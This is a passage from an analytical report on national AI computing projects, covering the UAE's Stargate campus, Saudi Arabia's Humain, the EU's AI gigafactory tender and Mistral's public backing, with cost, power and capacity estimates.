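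On September 11 Reuters reported that the UAE was revising its plans for the campus. Four of its six sources said the project would now probably become a network of data centres across the country. Officials were considering underground buildings, and sites inside mountains for the most sensitive data, such as the military's. The redesign also includes interceptors against drones and missiles. The first phase is to stay where it is, with extra protection. G42 replied that work was progressing as planned and that it kept the project's details under continuous review, but it did not deny that the later phases could move.

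A dispersed campus would be harder to destroy but more expensive. Every site needs its own grid connection, backup power and cooling, as the consultant Andrea Zanon points out in The National. Splitting up the chips can also slow a large training run, especially if each site is small. Four sites of a gigawatt each could still train very large models, whereas forty sites of 100 megawatts each would be better suited to inference, which needs much less communication between distant chips. So the war could shift the later phases further from developing models towards serving users.

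Foreign investors are more cautious than the Emirati state. Construction has continued on more than $100 billion of large AI projects across the Gulf, but insurance costs have risen sharply. The consultant Tahir Gok told EnterpriseAM that the boards of several international developers had become warier of new investment in the region. Winston Ma of New York University, quoted in Al-Eqtisadiah, sees a risk that the Gulf's huge projects will become expensive buildings without servers unless Western cloud companies make long-term commitments. Abu Dhabi can finance the buildings itself, but it has planned most of the campus for American tenants.

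### Electricity

At full load, Stargate UAE, the first phase of the campus, would use 8.8 terawatt-hours (million megawatt-hours) of electricity a year. The UAE used about 173 terawatt-hours in 2025, including about 3 for all its data centres, according to Wood Mackenzie figures that Zanon cites. The first phase would use almost three times as much as those data centres, equal to 5 percent of national consumption in 2025. The full campus would use 44 terawatt-hours, equal to a quarter of that consumption.

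The real figures could be higher, because Epoch AI's one-gigawatt figure covers only the computing equipment, and cooling takes a lot of energy in the Gulf's heat. Assuming that cooling and other losses add 30 percent, the first phase would need 11.4 terawatt-hours a year.

The UAE is also building power stations that could supply the campus. A $6.1 billion project with 5.2 gigawatts of solar panels and 19 gigawatt-hours of batteries is due to supply 1 gigawatt around the clock from 2027, and its developers have secured the financing. State-backed companies are also building a 1-gigawatt gas-fired plant at Al Dhafra specifically for data centres, with $980 million of financing. Together, the two projects could comfortably supply the first phase, but the full campus would need at least another 3 gigawatts, even if no other customer used any of the new supply.

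The gas plant costs about 3 percent as much as the data centre it could power, so the UAE's main advantage is probably speed rather than cheap electricity. State-backed companies plan the power stations, the grid and much of the demand together. In the United States, a developer can wait years for a grid connection, behind projects totalling about 2,300 gigawatts. In The National's *UAE has opportunity to reinvent itself as exporter of intelligence* (2026), Peng Xiao, the chief executive of G42, says American partners come to the UAE for computing capacity "because we are able to deliver now". No part of Stargate UAE is confirmed to be running, so his claim is still partly promotional.

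### Falcon, Jais and K2

The UAE also develops its own models, and three years ago it was closer to the frontier than most countries are today. The Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre of the Abu Dhabi government, released Falcon 180B in September 2023. The institute trained the 180-billion-parameter model from scratch on 3.5 trillion tokens, using Nvidia chips rented through Amazon's cloud. That works out to about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly twice the compute used for A.X K1 and a fifth of that used for GPT-4, which was then six months old. The institute then turned to smaller models, and the largest in its 2025 Falcon-H1 family has 34 billion parameters.

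Jais is a family of models for Arabic and English. G42 developed it with the American chip company Cerebras and the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), which Abu Dhabi founded in 2019. The first Jais, from 2023, has only 13 billion parameters, but its developers trained it from scratch, with much more Arabic text than American labs were using at the time.

MBZUAI leads the work on K2. Its reasoning model, K2 Think, came out in September 2025, four months after the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China. The developers built the 32-billion-parameter model on Qwen 2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Using downloaded parameters doesn't require a continuing relationship with Alibaba, but the choice of Qwen showed how useful Chinese models are to developers who cannot afford to train a comparable one. MBZUAI has since trained a 70-billion-parameter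 base model from scratch, and in January 2026 it released a new K2 Think built on that model.

The Emirati models are not near the frontier now. CNAS found in August that all sovereign models trained from scratch lag far behind, and that includes the Emirati ones. Kimi K3 has 40 times as many parameters as MBZUAI's base model, though size is a crude measure and a small model can be good at Arabic or mathematics. Emirati institutions have nevertheless shown that they prefer OpenAI's models for demanding work. The national oil company, ADNOC, already had an AI system built on a model with 70 billion parameters, but in November it signed up to use OpenAI's platform for planning production and sales, according to UA.News' *从石油到人工智能*. G42, which helped to create Jais, now distributes OpenAI's models through Inception42.

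The Emirati models are still useful as a fallback. If the US government cut off OpenAI's service, an agency could switch to Falcon or K2 and still have a working system, though it would get worse answers.

### A supplier to the American labs

Stargate UAE extends the capacity of American labs. G42, an Emirati company, pays for much of the construction, so OpenAI gets a large data centre without having to finance it alone. G42 may make a good profit from the rent, but OpenAI keeps the revenue from users, which helps pay for its next model. MGX also invests directly in the labs.

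The UAE earns rent from the campus, and Joshi argues that hosting American computers and investing in American companies has also given it more leverage in Washington and more secure access to the best models. Some American critics agree about the leverage and dislike the project for that reason. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment has long argued that such data centres make the United States too dependent on other countries. At 200 megawatts, the campus is too small for the United States to depend on it much. If all 5 gigawatts were running American models, closing the campus would hurt both countries.

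The same buildings could in principle support a rival to the American labs. If G42 gave MBZUAI the first 200 megawatts for 73 days, as long as SK Telecom's training run, the university could train a model with more than 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, over 15 times the compute used for GPT-4. But the university would need far more researchers, and G42 would have to give up OpenAI's rent and persuade the US government to keep supplying chips to a competitor of American companies. Abu Dhabi has shown no sign of wanting to try. Xiao has said he wants the country to export intelligence as it now exports energy, and OpenAI will supply most of that intelligence in the first phase.

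## Saudi Arabia: Humain's search for customers and finance

Humain is a Saudi state company that builds data centres, sells cloud computing and develops Arabic AI models. The Public Investment Fund (PIF), the kingdom's $900 billion sovereign wealth fund, launched it in May 2025. Like G42 in Abu Dhabi, Humain wants foreign AI companies as tenants, but it started later and has to raise more of its money from outside the state.

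Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, previously ran the digital arm of Aramco, the state oil company. Aramco took a 49 percent stake in Humain on November 1, 2026, and PIF holds the other 51 percent. Aramco is contributing about 9.9 billion riyals ($2.6 billion) in cash during 2026, along with AI, computing and digital assets, according to Arab News' *Aramco closes $2.6bn deal for 49% stake in Humain*. When PIF and Aramco first outlined the deal in 2025, Aramco's AI assets included its digital subsidiary and a data centre with 19,000 inference chips from the American company Groq, according to Middle East AI News' *Aramco to merge AI assets with HUMAIN*. Aramco also plans to use Humain's services in its own operations, which would make it a customer as well as an owner.

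### Targets and working capacity

Humain originally planned to build 1.9 gigawatts of data centres by 2030 and 6.6 gigawatts by 2034, at a cost of about $77 billion, EnterpriseAM reported in 2025. The company now aims for 1.7 gigawatts in 2027, 3 gigawatts by 2030 and more than 6 gigawatts by 2034.

The $77 billion seems to leave out the chips. It works out at $11.7 million per megawatt, which matches the industry average for building a data centre that Amin gave in Martin's *The ‘Switzerland’ of AI* (2026), an interview for the news site Semafor: $11 million to $12 million. At that price, 3 gigawatts would cost $33 billion to $36 billion. Jensen Huang expects Nvidia to receive $35 billion per gigawatt, and adding that brings the total to about $140 billion.

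The table lists the targets beside the projects that have a contract, a loan or a construction site. Some of the projects overlap, so adding up their megawatts would count some capacity twice.

| Capacity | What it is | Status in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Over 6,000 MW | Target for 2034 | Announced |
| 3,000 MW | Target for 2030 | Announced |
| 1,700 MW | Target for 2027 | Announced |
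| Up to 1,000 MW | Substations and grid connections | Loan of up to $373m signed |
| 250 MW | Data centres built by the Saudi firm MIS | Contract of about $2.3bn signed, work starting |
| 100 MW | Data centre at Neom, on the Red Sea | Under construction |
| Up to 84 MW | About 27,000 Nvidia chips | First 14 MW due by the end of the year, the rest planned |
| About 25 MW | Chips | Loan of up to $293m signed |

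Humain has some capacity in operation. TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin’s Humain flexes its AI muscle* (2026) reported in September that an Nvidia-based cloud was serving Saudi government bodies and businesses, and that a system of AMD chips was also live. Humain gave the chip types for these systems but not their capacity in megawatts. In August 2025, it planned to open sites in Riyadh and Dammam by mid-2026 with up to 100 megawatts each, but it is not clear how much of that is running.

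The 2027 target is very hard to believe. All the data centres in Saudi Arabia had a combined capacity of 467 megawatts in early 2026, according to official figures in Hancock's *Saudi’s Humain turns to outside investment* (2026). Humain alone would have to add several times as much by the end of 2027. MENA Startup Digest's *Humain Expands Saudi AI Data Centre Project to 250MW With MIS Deal* reports that the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal expects the whole country to reach only 1 gigawatt by 2030. It also reports that Humain's contract with MIS is worth nearly seven times MIS's 2025 revenue, so MIS will have to grow very fast to deliver it.

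Much of the planned capacity is on a single campus east of Riyadh, with six plots of a gigawatt each. Humain says construction began in March 2026 and will deliver the first gigawatt by 2027. *Humain*, an entry in MEED Projects' construction database, still showed no progress in May and lists November 2029 as the campus's completion date.

The new loans come from the National Infrastructure Fund, a state lender, and Arab News gives their terms. One, of up to 1.1 billion riyals, will help Humain buy chips that draw about 25 megawatts. At Huang's prices, that many Nvidia chips would cost $875 million, so the loan would cover about a third of the bill if drawn in full. The other, of up to 1.4 billion riyals, is for grid works that could supply up to a gigawatt of computing equipment, about 40 times what the chips would draw.

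Land and electricity seem easy for Humain to secure. Amin asked the energy ministry to find government land near substations, and officials took less than six weeks to identify 211 plots with more than 14 gigawatts of capacity, according to Fierce Network's *Humain plugs in to 'remarkable,' plentiful power for AI advantage*.

Humain's October agreement with Nvidia is also small compared with the targets. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that the agreement starts with 14 megawatts, or about 6,000 chips, in the last quarter of 2026. Another 70 megawatts of Nvidia's next-generation Vera Rubin chips would follow from mid-2027, subject to final agreements. The full 84 megawatts is 5 percent of Humain's target for 2027. By comparison, Amazon installs 27,000 chips in less than five days.

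### Borrowing against tenants

Humain wants its customers' contracts to pay for most of the construction. Developers have long financed ordinary data centres this way, as Observer's *Meet the Data Center Builders Behind A.I.’s Next IPO Wave* (2026) explains. A developer signs a tenant such as Microsoft, a bank lends against the lease, and the rent repays the loan over 10 or 15 years.

For a 100-megawatt data centre costing $1.15 billion, the steps would be roughly these:

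1. Humain signs a tenant before it builds, or early in construction.
2. It shows the contract to lenders, who judge whether the tenant can pay the rent for as long as the loan lasts.
3. Outside investors buy part of the project. Amin wants shareholders to provide 30 percent of the money and third parties 70 percent, in debt and equity. Humain's owners would then pay $345 million and outsiders $805 million.
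4. The tenant buys its own chips, or a separate fund pays for them.

This lets the state's money build much more capacity. Aramco's $2.6 billion would pay for about 225 megawatts of buildings on its own, or about 750 megawatts if outsiders paid 70 percent, as in Amin's ratio. If Humain also had to buy the chips, the same sum would support fewer than 200 megawatts, even at that ratio.

The plan only works if lenders trust the tenants. Amin told Martin that lenders first ask "who's your offtaker?", meaning the customer that has agreed to take the capacity. Many AI companies are only a few years old, and Observer notes that commercial lenders will not rely on one such company to repay the debt on a very large campus. Amin says he could build faster but is matching construction to demand.

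Humain needs this arrangement because PIF has become more careful with money. Kurt Davis of Alvarez & Marsal told Hancock that PIF has said explicitly that its companies must draw less on the state. CNA's *Saudi AI firms Humain, DataVolt partner for data center* reports that low oil prices and cost overruns have already forced the kingdom to scale back Neom, the new city where Humain is building one of its data centres. PIF also borrows, and two days after the Aramco deal closed it announced $3 billion of credit facilities backed by Italy's export credit agency.

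The money Humain has secured this year comes largely from other parts of the state. Aramco is a state company and the National Infrastructure Fund is a state lender, so their cash and loans reduce PIF's financial burden more than the kingdom's.

Private money is further off. Blackstone's data-centre company AirTrunk announced a partnership with Humain in October 2025, with an initial investment of about $3 billion. Amin says that money is committed but that Humain has not yet reached his 70 percent goal. Humain is also planning a $2.5 billion fund to help finance the 250 megawatts that MIS is building. As of September, the fund's manager needed the Saudi regulator's approval before it could approach investors, according to Middle East AI News (2026).

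Amin also wants to list Humain's shares in Riyadh and New York by 2029. Davis sees the timing as a problem because Humain would be selling shares in the middle of construction, with most of its spending still to come.

Outside owners could also help Humain get chips. Mohammed Soliman of the advisory firm McLarty Associates told Hancock that Humain is preparing for an arrangement like G42's with Washington. For now, Humain needs an individual licence for each shipment, even under the approval it received in November 2025 for up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

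### The tenants

Amin told Martin that Humain sells all its capacity before deploying it. That may well be true of the modest amount now running, but Humain is much less certain to secure the large tenants.

| Customer | Capacity | State of the agreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| xAI | 500 MW | Deal announced in November 2025 |
| Amazon | 150,000 chips | Deal announced in November 2025 |
| Together AI, an American cloud company | 250 MW | Joint project announced |
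| Luma AI, an American video company | 100 MW | Announced as first client of a venture with AMD and Cisco |
| Nebius, a Dutch cloud company | Up to 50 MW | Preliminary framework, October 2026 |
| Unnamed American client | 50 MW | Set aside in the Nvidia plan, final agreements still needed |
| Adobe | Not disclosed | Moving some AI work to Humain's systems |

The announcements do not show that any of the large tenants has to pay rent. Nebius's framework is explicitly preliminary. Nebius would take half of the 100 megawatts under construction at Neom, in phases from the last quarter of 2027, and rent computing power to its own customers. Humain would have to share that business with DataVolt, the Saudi firm that will own and operate the site.

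The xAI deal accounts for over half of the megawatts in the table. Fortune (2025) reported that Humain had signed it and that Nvidia would supply the chips. But eleven months later, EnterpriseAM described Nebius as Humain's first international anchor customer, which suggests that xAI had not yet made a firm commitment. xAI's need for Saudi capacity is also less obvious now that its owner, SpaceX, rents computing power to Anthropic.

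Humain also invested $3 billion in xAI shortly before SpaceX bought the company, and its stake became about 0.24 percent of SpaceX, according to ServerNews' *Humain из Саудовской Аравии инвестировала $3 млрд в стартап xAI Илона Маска*. The investment is larger than the cash Aramco is paying for its 49 percent of Humain.

Amin wants to make this kind of link a requirement through a planned venture capital fund of at least $10 billion, which will invest only in companies that agree to use Saudi data centres or bring staff to the kingdom. The fund could help fill the data centres, but lenders should be wary of customers that pay Humain with money it has invested in them.

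War makes it harder still to sign tenants for a decade or more. On October 10 the Houthis, an Iran-backed movement that controls much of Yemen, attacked Riyadh's airport, killing at least 13 people and injuring more than 300. Organisers then postponed an investment conference. Customers already knew that data centres could be targets, because Iranian drones had hit Amazon's in the UAE in March. In early September, before the airport attack, Humain said that its timetable was on track despite the war.

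Nebius signed its framework 11 days after the attack, so the danger has not deterred every customer. But Nebius can probably withdraw at little cost, while a bank that lends for 15 years cannot. If a strike stops the servers, it may also stop the rent that repays the loan.

### ALLaM and borrowed models

Humain released a 34-billion-parameter version of ALLaM, its own family of models, in August 2025, together with a chat app for users in Saudi Arabia. More than 120 AI specialists worked on the two products, and over 600 subject experts helped refine the model, according to Arabian Business' *Saudi’s HUMAIN launches Arabic-first AI model fluent in Islamic values and heritage*. Humain called the model the most advanced Arabic model built in the Arab world.

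The competition among Arabic-language models is close. In January 2026 TII, the Abu Dhabi institute that develops Falcon, reported that its new 7-billion-parameter Arabic model beat the ALLaM model of the same size (TII, 2026). TII, a rival, made this comparison itself, and the result is weak evidence about the larger ALLaM. Microsoft plans to offer ALLaM to its business customers.

Amin acknowledges that ALLaM is not a frontier model. He told Martin that the project used about 4,000 chips and taught his team how such models work, but that frontier training needs far more chips and researchers with deep experience. He thinks the region will catch up eventually, and the American company Reflection AI is helping Humain improve ALLaM with that aim. In the short term, he plans to run other developers' open-weight models on Saudi servers.

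Humain's most capable Arabic model may already be one that a Chinese company made for it. In September, HUMAIN (2026) presented humain-m3, a 428-billion-parameter model it had commissioned from MiniMax. The model builds on MiniMax's M3, with further training on more than a trillion tokens of Arabic. Humain reports that humain-m3 had the highest average score on seven Arabic benchmarks among the frontier models it tested. Those benchmarks don't show that the model matches the American labs' best in coding or research.

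Amin has since promised that a 3-trillion-parameter open-weight model will be available in Saudi Arabia on December 15. In Arab News' *HUMAIN CEO unveils December AI stack rollout, HUMAIN+ launch plans for 2027*, he says Humain is "bringing" this model and will own the whole system around it, but he does not name the model's developer. Humain has shown no sign of having the chips to train a model that large, so it will probably host someone else's.

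That would still give Saudi ministries a fallback if Washington cut off American models again. Amin often calls Humain a "Switzerland" for open models, neutral between the United States and China, though the servers run on American chips.

### A landlord's share

Saudi Arabia could build a large data centre without borrowing, but it could not match the American companies' spending from its own savings. Three gigawatts of data centre capacity, including chips, would cost about a sixth of PIF's assets, many of which are tied up in companies and building projects. Even if PIF could sell everything for $900 billion, the money would cover only about 15 months of investment by Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta at this year's rate.

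Renting out buildings is a sensible response. A landlord with a good lease earns the same rent whichever model wins, and a tenant that buys its own chips bears the loss when they go out of date. But the landlord also misses most of the gain. Each dollar of computing brings Anthropic nearly $7 from paying customers, and rent for the building is only part of that dollar.

Tenants also occupy the capacity that Humain would need to train a better model. Of the 84 megawatts in the Nvidia plan, 50 are for the American client. The other 34 would hold about 12,000 chips, which Humain's cloud customers will also want to use.

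## The European Union: joint purchases from AI gigafactories

The European Union's AI programme grew out of its scientific supercomputers. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, in which the EU, participating countries and private partners pool money, had installed 12 of them by July 2026, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). JUPITER in Germany and Alice Recoque in France are Europe's first exascale machines, which can perform at least a billion billion operations a second. Researchers, companies and public bodies can apply for time on them.

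EuroHPC is also setting up 19 "AI factories", which offer start-ups and small companies free support. Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner for technological sovereignty, said in November that some were running and others were still under construction (Diário de Notícias, *Comissão "lamenta" atraso nas "gigafábricas" de IA, mas entende*).

JUPITER powers the strongest of these AI factories. EuroHPC estimates that JUPITER's AI chips have about as much computing power as 24,000 Nvidia H100s, so it could repeat the training of South Korea's A.X K1 in about five days if nobody else were using it. The first two buildings of Stargate UAE will have roughly ten times as much computing power as JUPITER.

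The EU's next step is the "AI gigafactory", a data centre with at least three to four times JUPITER's AI computing power. On July 30, 2026, EuroHPC invited bids to build up to seven of them. It has not chosen winners, and construction has not begun.

### A promise to buy computing time

Consortia of companies, investors and public bodies will finance, build and run the gigafactories, which the EU will not own. EuroHPC and 18 member states will buy some of the computing time. A January 2026 regulation also allowed the EU to pay part of the construction cost directly, but the tender uses only advance purchases, as Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains. The 18 countries include Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Poland but not the Netherlands, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private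 investment boost*.

The tender has two lots, and each project has two phases. The table gives the terms in EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026), with computing power measured in H100s.

| | Lot 1: medium | Lot 2: large |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of projects | Up to 4 | Up to 3 |
| Minimum computing power, phase 1 | 25,000 H100s | 40,000 H100s |
| Minimum computing power, phase 2 | 75,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
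| Minimum power capacity, phase 2 | 120 MW | 150 MW |
| EU money per project, phase 1 (budgeted) | Up to €100m | Up to €200m |
| EU money per project, phase 2 (not yet budgeted) | Up to €400m | Up to €800m |

A winning consortium signs a framework contract and a first purchase contract, then has up to 18 months to get the site working. The public buyers pay for five years, starting only once the site has passed a technical audit and begun operating. If money for phase 2 becomes available, the consortium has another 12 months to install the remaining chips.

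Four projects at €500 million and three at €1 billion add up to €5 billion of EU money. Member states must at least match it, bringing the total to at least €10 billion. But only €1 billion of the EU's share is in its current budget. The other €4 billion depends on the budget for 2028 to 2034, which is still under negotiation. For now, the seven sites can expect about €2 billion of public orders, including the national share, and none of that money has been spent.

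The European Commission also expects at least €20 billion from private investors, for a total of €30 billion. That total is slightly misleading, because the public money is payment for a service and arrives after the site opens. The consortia have to raise nearly all the construction money first, and EuroHPC estimates the cost at €4 billion to €5 billion or more per site. A large gigafactory's guaranteed public orders in phase 1 come to €400 million, at most a tenth of that cost.

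Those orders are worth €80 million a year. At an assumed price of €2 per H100-hour, they would cover 40 million hours, or about 11 percent of what a site with 40,000 H100s can supply in a year. The consortium would have to sell the rest to other customers.

### Why the minimums are easier to meet than they look

EuroHPC wants the latest chips, so consortia are unlikely to buy tens of thousands of H100s, which are now old. EuroHPC counts each chip in Nvidia's new Vera Rubin racks as 7.26 H100s. A large gigafactory could therefore meet its final minimum with about 13,800 of these chips, and a medium one with about 10,300.

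The required power capacity of 150 megawatts is far more than a bidder would need to supply the minimum computing power. Judging by Humain's planned installation in Saudi Arabia, the 13,800 Vera Rubin chips needed to reach that minimum would use about 46 megawatts. A consortium that used all 150 megawatts for these chips would have more than three times the minimum computing power. Bidders can propose a smaller power capacity if they justify it.

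The EU's purchases also may not exceed 17 percent of what the consortium spends on computing equipment, which limits what a small site can earn. A large gigafactory would need €5.9 billion of equipment to receive the full €1 billion. At Jensen Huang's figure of $35 billion per gigawatt for Nvidia's products, the minimum 13,800 chips would cost about $1.6 billion, so the EU could pay at most about $270 million. Public buyers will therefore spend much less than the €10 billion maximum unless the consortia build well beyond the minimum.

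These minimums date from July. On November 19, Economía Digital's *Bruselas endurece las reglas de las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that Brussels was now demanding more powerful chips, which would push bidders towards Nvidia's most expensive ones.

### The Spanish bid

Spain shows how much more a government may have to put in. Its consortium wants to build a large gigafactory on two sites, in Catalonia and near Madrid, for about €5 billion. According to Infobae, Banco Santander, the builder ACS and the telecoms company Telefónica will each own 15.67 percent and the AI company Multiverse Computing 4 percent, giving private shareholders a narrow majority. The Spanish government will hold just under 48 percent and Catalonia 1 percent.

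The Spanish government has authorised €719 million for its stake. If all shareholders pay the same price per share, the company will have about €1.5 billion in equity and must find another €3.5 billion, presumably mostly from lenders. Spain has also approved €300 million to buy services through EuroHPC, so it would be both a part-owner of the gigafactory and one of its main customers.

France has been more cautious. On the day the tender opened, it promised to buy €100 million of computing from a project in France, Agence Europe reported. That matches the EU's phase 1 contribution to a medium site. For a large site, France would have to double its commitment or find partner countries, and it said it would look for partners.

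### Nearly two years of delays

The Commission announced the gigafactories in February 2025, with a €20 billion fund for up to five sites. By June it had received 76 expressions of interest, covering 60 possible locations in 16 countries. It planned to open the formal tender that December, but postponed it to January or February 2026 because officials were still working on the legal framework, according to Orru's *EU startet Ausschreibung für KI-Gigafabriken Anfang 2026*. The tender opened at the end of July.

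Bids were originally due on November 12. On October 22, Infobae, citing unnamed sources, reported that the Commission had moved the deadline to December 3 after receiving none. Bidders for complicated contracts often wait until the last days, so the lack of bids three weeks before the deadline is weak evidence that they had lost interest, but the extensions that followed are more worrying.

On November 5, EuroHPC moved the deadline for medium sites to February 4, 2027, so that member states could finish their budget procedures and commit money. It also cancelled all submissions already in its system, for technical reasons, and told bidders to start again. In late November, EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) still listed December 3 as the deadline for large sites, but on November 30 El Derecho reported a further extension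 to December 30. EuroHPC has not said how many bids it has received.

Virkkunen called the delay "very regrettable" in ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026), but said member states had asked for it so they could arrange financing and contracts. She hopes the projects can start within a year. Some bidders are losing patience. Jan Kavalírek, who works on the Czech bid at České Radiokomunikace, complained in Lupa.cz's *Sliby vs. realita* that another unexpected postponement did not look very professional.

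The first large sites could open in 2028 if EuroHPC signs their contracts by the middle of 2027. If it signs in November 2027, at the end of Virkkunen's year, they could open as late as May 2029. For medium sites, EuroHPC must also sign contracts before the EU's current budget ends on December 31, 2027, if it wants to use the money already set aside. That leaves less than 11 months after the February deadline to evaluate the bids and sign.

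### American chips under European control

The gigafactories will depend on American chips. *Europe’s Gigafactory Miracle — or Mirage?* (Cytera, 2026) notes that the processors can only come from American companies such as Nvidia and AMD, which have them made mainly in Taiwan and South Korea. Commissioner Virkkunen acknowledged in December 2025 that Europe could not yet develop or manufacture such chips and planned to buy them abroad. The Commission has since signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure access to their hardware, but these do not guarantee delivery.

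The European Commission's longer-term reply, given on its page about the programme, is that large, predictable demand from the gigafactories will encourage chip design in Europe. The tender does little to bring this about. Bidders must plan to have European-controlled software running within four years of opening, but the tender only encourages European chips and lets each bidder judge whether they are good enough.

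The Commission's other reply is that control of the site matters more than the origin of the chips. Thomas Regnier, a spokesperson, said in Techzine's *EU’s €20B AI gigafactory plan faces growing backlash* that the plan was about "sovereign compute", with European law protecting data from foreign interference. Under the tender rules, a company under European control must lead each consortium, qualified staff must run critical services from within the EU, and the site's operational data must stay there. American and Emirati companies can take part, but Chinese companies cannot, because China is not on the list of eligible countries.

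These rules address concerns about the CLOUD Act better than those about export controls. An order like the one that cut off access to Fable 5 in June would not switch off chips already installed in Spain, but the United States could refuse to license the next generation of chips, which a consortium would need for phase 2.

Cytera does not think imported chips are a problem in themselves, since no country makes everything in the supply chain. He worries more that European taxpayers will subsidise American and Asian suppliers by paying to fill data centres with expensive chips that too few customers use.

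### Finding customers

The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, points out that Europe has only one leading AI lab, the French company Mistral, so a gigafactory can't easily rely on one big developer to fill it. Mistral is also building its own data centres. The think tank interface argues that the EU has treated a shortage of computing power as the main problem and neglected the question of who would use more of it. The experts interviewed for *The AI Gigafactory* agreed that there was no clear business case and described industrial demand as weak.

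Bidders seem to share these doubts. Three participants in the process said early interest was giving way to scepticism about the business model, according to Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill*, which relays another outlet's report. Industry experts told the same outlet that very few companies want to rent computing power to train their own models. They estimated that 30 percent of demand is for training and 70 percent for running finished models.

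Two other complaints in the report are overstated. The first is that public money covers 34 percent of the cost of the chips alone, but the tender also includes networking, cooling and software in the costs used to set the limit. The second concerns a fixed split of capacity between training and use. That split applies only to the computing time that public buyers purchase, and EuroHPC can change it in later contracts. In the first contract with a medium site, half of the purchased time is for teams that build or adapt models, and half is for ready-made AI services, which a ministry can use without AI specialists.

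The Commission usually cites the 76 expressions of interest as evidence of demand, and Regnier called them "a powerful signal" in Science Business. But they were not binding and came from would-be builders, investors and governments, so they are little evidence of how many companies would pay for the computing power. The Czech bid offers better evidence, though on a small scale, because České Radiokomunikace has signed agreements with Multiverse Computing and the German company Polarise, which together want tens of megawatts.

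American companies could use the remaining capacity. The tender lets the largest cloud companies act as anchor customers and exempts the services they sell from the sovereignty rules, although the site must still screen their users. OpenAI said in 2025 that it had expressed interest in joining consortia. Open Future warns that the customers big enough to make a gigafactory viable are likely to include the companies whose dominance the EU wants to reduce. A bank would probably prefer Microsoft as a tenant to a dozen start-ups, for the same reasons that Humain's lenders ask about its tenants.

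Bidders that start with a few large customers must explain how they will attract more European ones over time. The Bertelsmann Stiftung suggests designing the sites for many smaller clients from the start, with software and expert help included. That suits Europe's economy better than waiting for another AI developer like Mistral. It would also shift the gigafactories from challenging frontier labs toward serving companies that adapt existing models.

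### Seven sites in at least seven countries

EuroHPC expects the gigafactories to be in at least seven member states. No project can win without a firm funding commitment from its host country, so a strong bid can lose to a weaker one if its government has not budgeted for the project. The rule gives governments a reason to contribute, but it also means the chips are distributed according to national budgets rather than running costs.

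The wide distribution of sites is partly deliberate, though it is a disadvantage for training a frontier model. Bids that span several countries can score well by supporting more research centres and start-ups, and separate sites suit public bodies that want their data nearby.

A finished large gigafactory that met only the minimum could perform a little over 10²⁶ FLOP in 73 days, about as much as the largest training runs of 2024, but it would have to turn away every other customer. Public buyers can ask for a large undivided block of chips to train a model, but the operator only has to make its best efforts to provide one.

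### The finished programme and the American labs

At minimum, the seven gigafactories together will have the computing power of 600,000 H100s and a power capacity of 930 megawatts. At that size, the whole European programme would be slightly smaller than each of the five American data centres that Epoch AI expected to reach about a gigawatt during 2026.

The gigafactories also compare poorly with the Abu Dhabi project. EuroHPC rates Nvidia's Blackwell data-centre chips at three or more H100s each. If the roughly 100,000 chips in the first two buildings of Stargate UAE are of that generation, they are worth at least 300,000 H100s, half of what all seven gigafactories together must provide.

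At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic spends about $42 billion a year on computing, more than the €30 billion the Commission hopes to raise for seven sites over several years. Most of Anthropic's spending, however, is for renting and running data centres rather than building them. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI chief cools chipmakers’ inflated expectations*, OpenAI has committed to 12 gigawatts by 2030. That is about 13 times the minimum for the European sites.

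Some consortia may build more than the minimum, since the tender sets no upper limit and gives extra points for scale, but the ceilings on EU funding would still apply. The second phase cannot draw on the next EU budget before 2028, and the sites must open before they install the additional chips, so Europe is unlikely to have a full-size gigafactory before 2029.

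## France: Mistral and public support for a private developer

Mistral, Europe's only leading AI lab, is a private company that several governments help to finance. Arthur Mensch, formerly of Google DeepMind, founded it in 2023 with two former Meta researchers, Timothée Lacroix and Guillaume Lample. It trains large models from scratch, releases the weights of many of them and increasingly owns the data centres they run on. Unlike Humain or G42, it is not controlled by a state or ruling family.

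### Owners and revenue

In September 2026 Mistral raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion. Samsung led the round, according to Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*. A year earlier the Dutch company ASML had led a €1.7 billion round, paying €1.3 billion for 11 percent of Mistral, as The Straits Times' *Mistral AI raises at $31 billion valuation in Samsung-led round* (2026) reports. Nvidia, which supplies Mistral's chips, is also a shareholder, as are several American venture capital firms.

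Mistral's annualised revenue had passed $400 million by July, after growing twentyfold, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft and Mistral strike multi-billion-dollar deal to build AI infrastructure across Europe*. Mint's *Mistral’s €3 billion open AI bet* reports that the company expects to exceed $1 billion this year. Anthropic's figure in October was about 80 times that. Mistral has more than 125 large companies as customers, including Airbus and HSBC, and operates in 20 countries. About 100 of its staff work in Asia and the Pacific, and it plans to double that number by 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Mistral expands Singapore operations with science hub*.

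### What the public sector contributes

Public bodies take part as shareholders, lenders and customers, but they have disclosed few of the sums.

| Public body | Role | Amount | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scaleup Europe Fund | Co-led the September share sale | Not disclosed | Invested |
| Luxembourg | Shareholder | Not disclosed | Invested |
| Bpifrance, the French public investment bank | Shareholder and lender | Part of an $830m bank loan | Invested, loan signed |
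| La Banque Postale, a state-owned French bank | Lender | Part of the same loan | Loan signed |
| Caisse des Dépôts, a French state financial institution | Buyer of computing power | Not disclosed | Committed for about five years |
| French armed forces | Customer | Not disclosed | Three-year contract |
| European Investment Bank (EIB) | Possible lender | About €1bn | Under appraisal in July |

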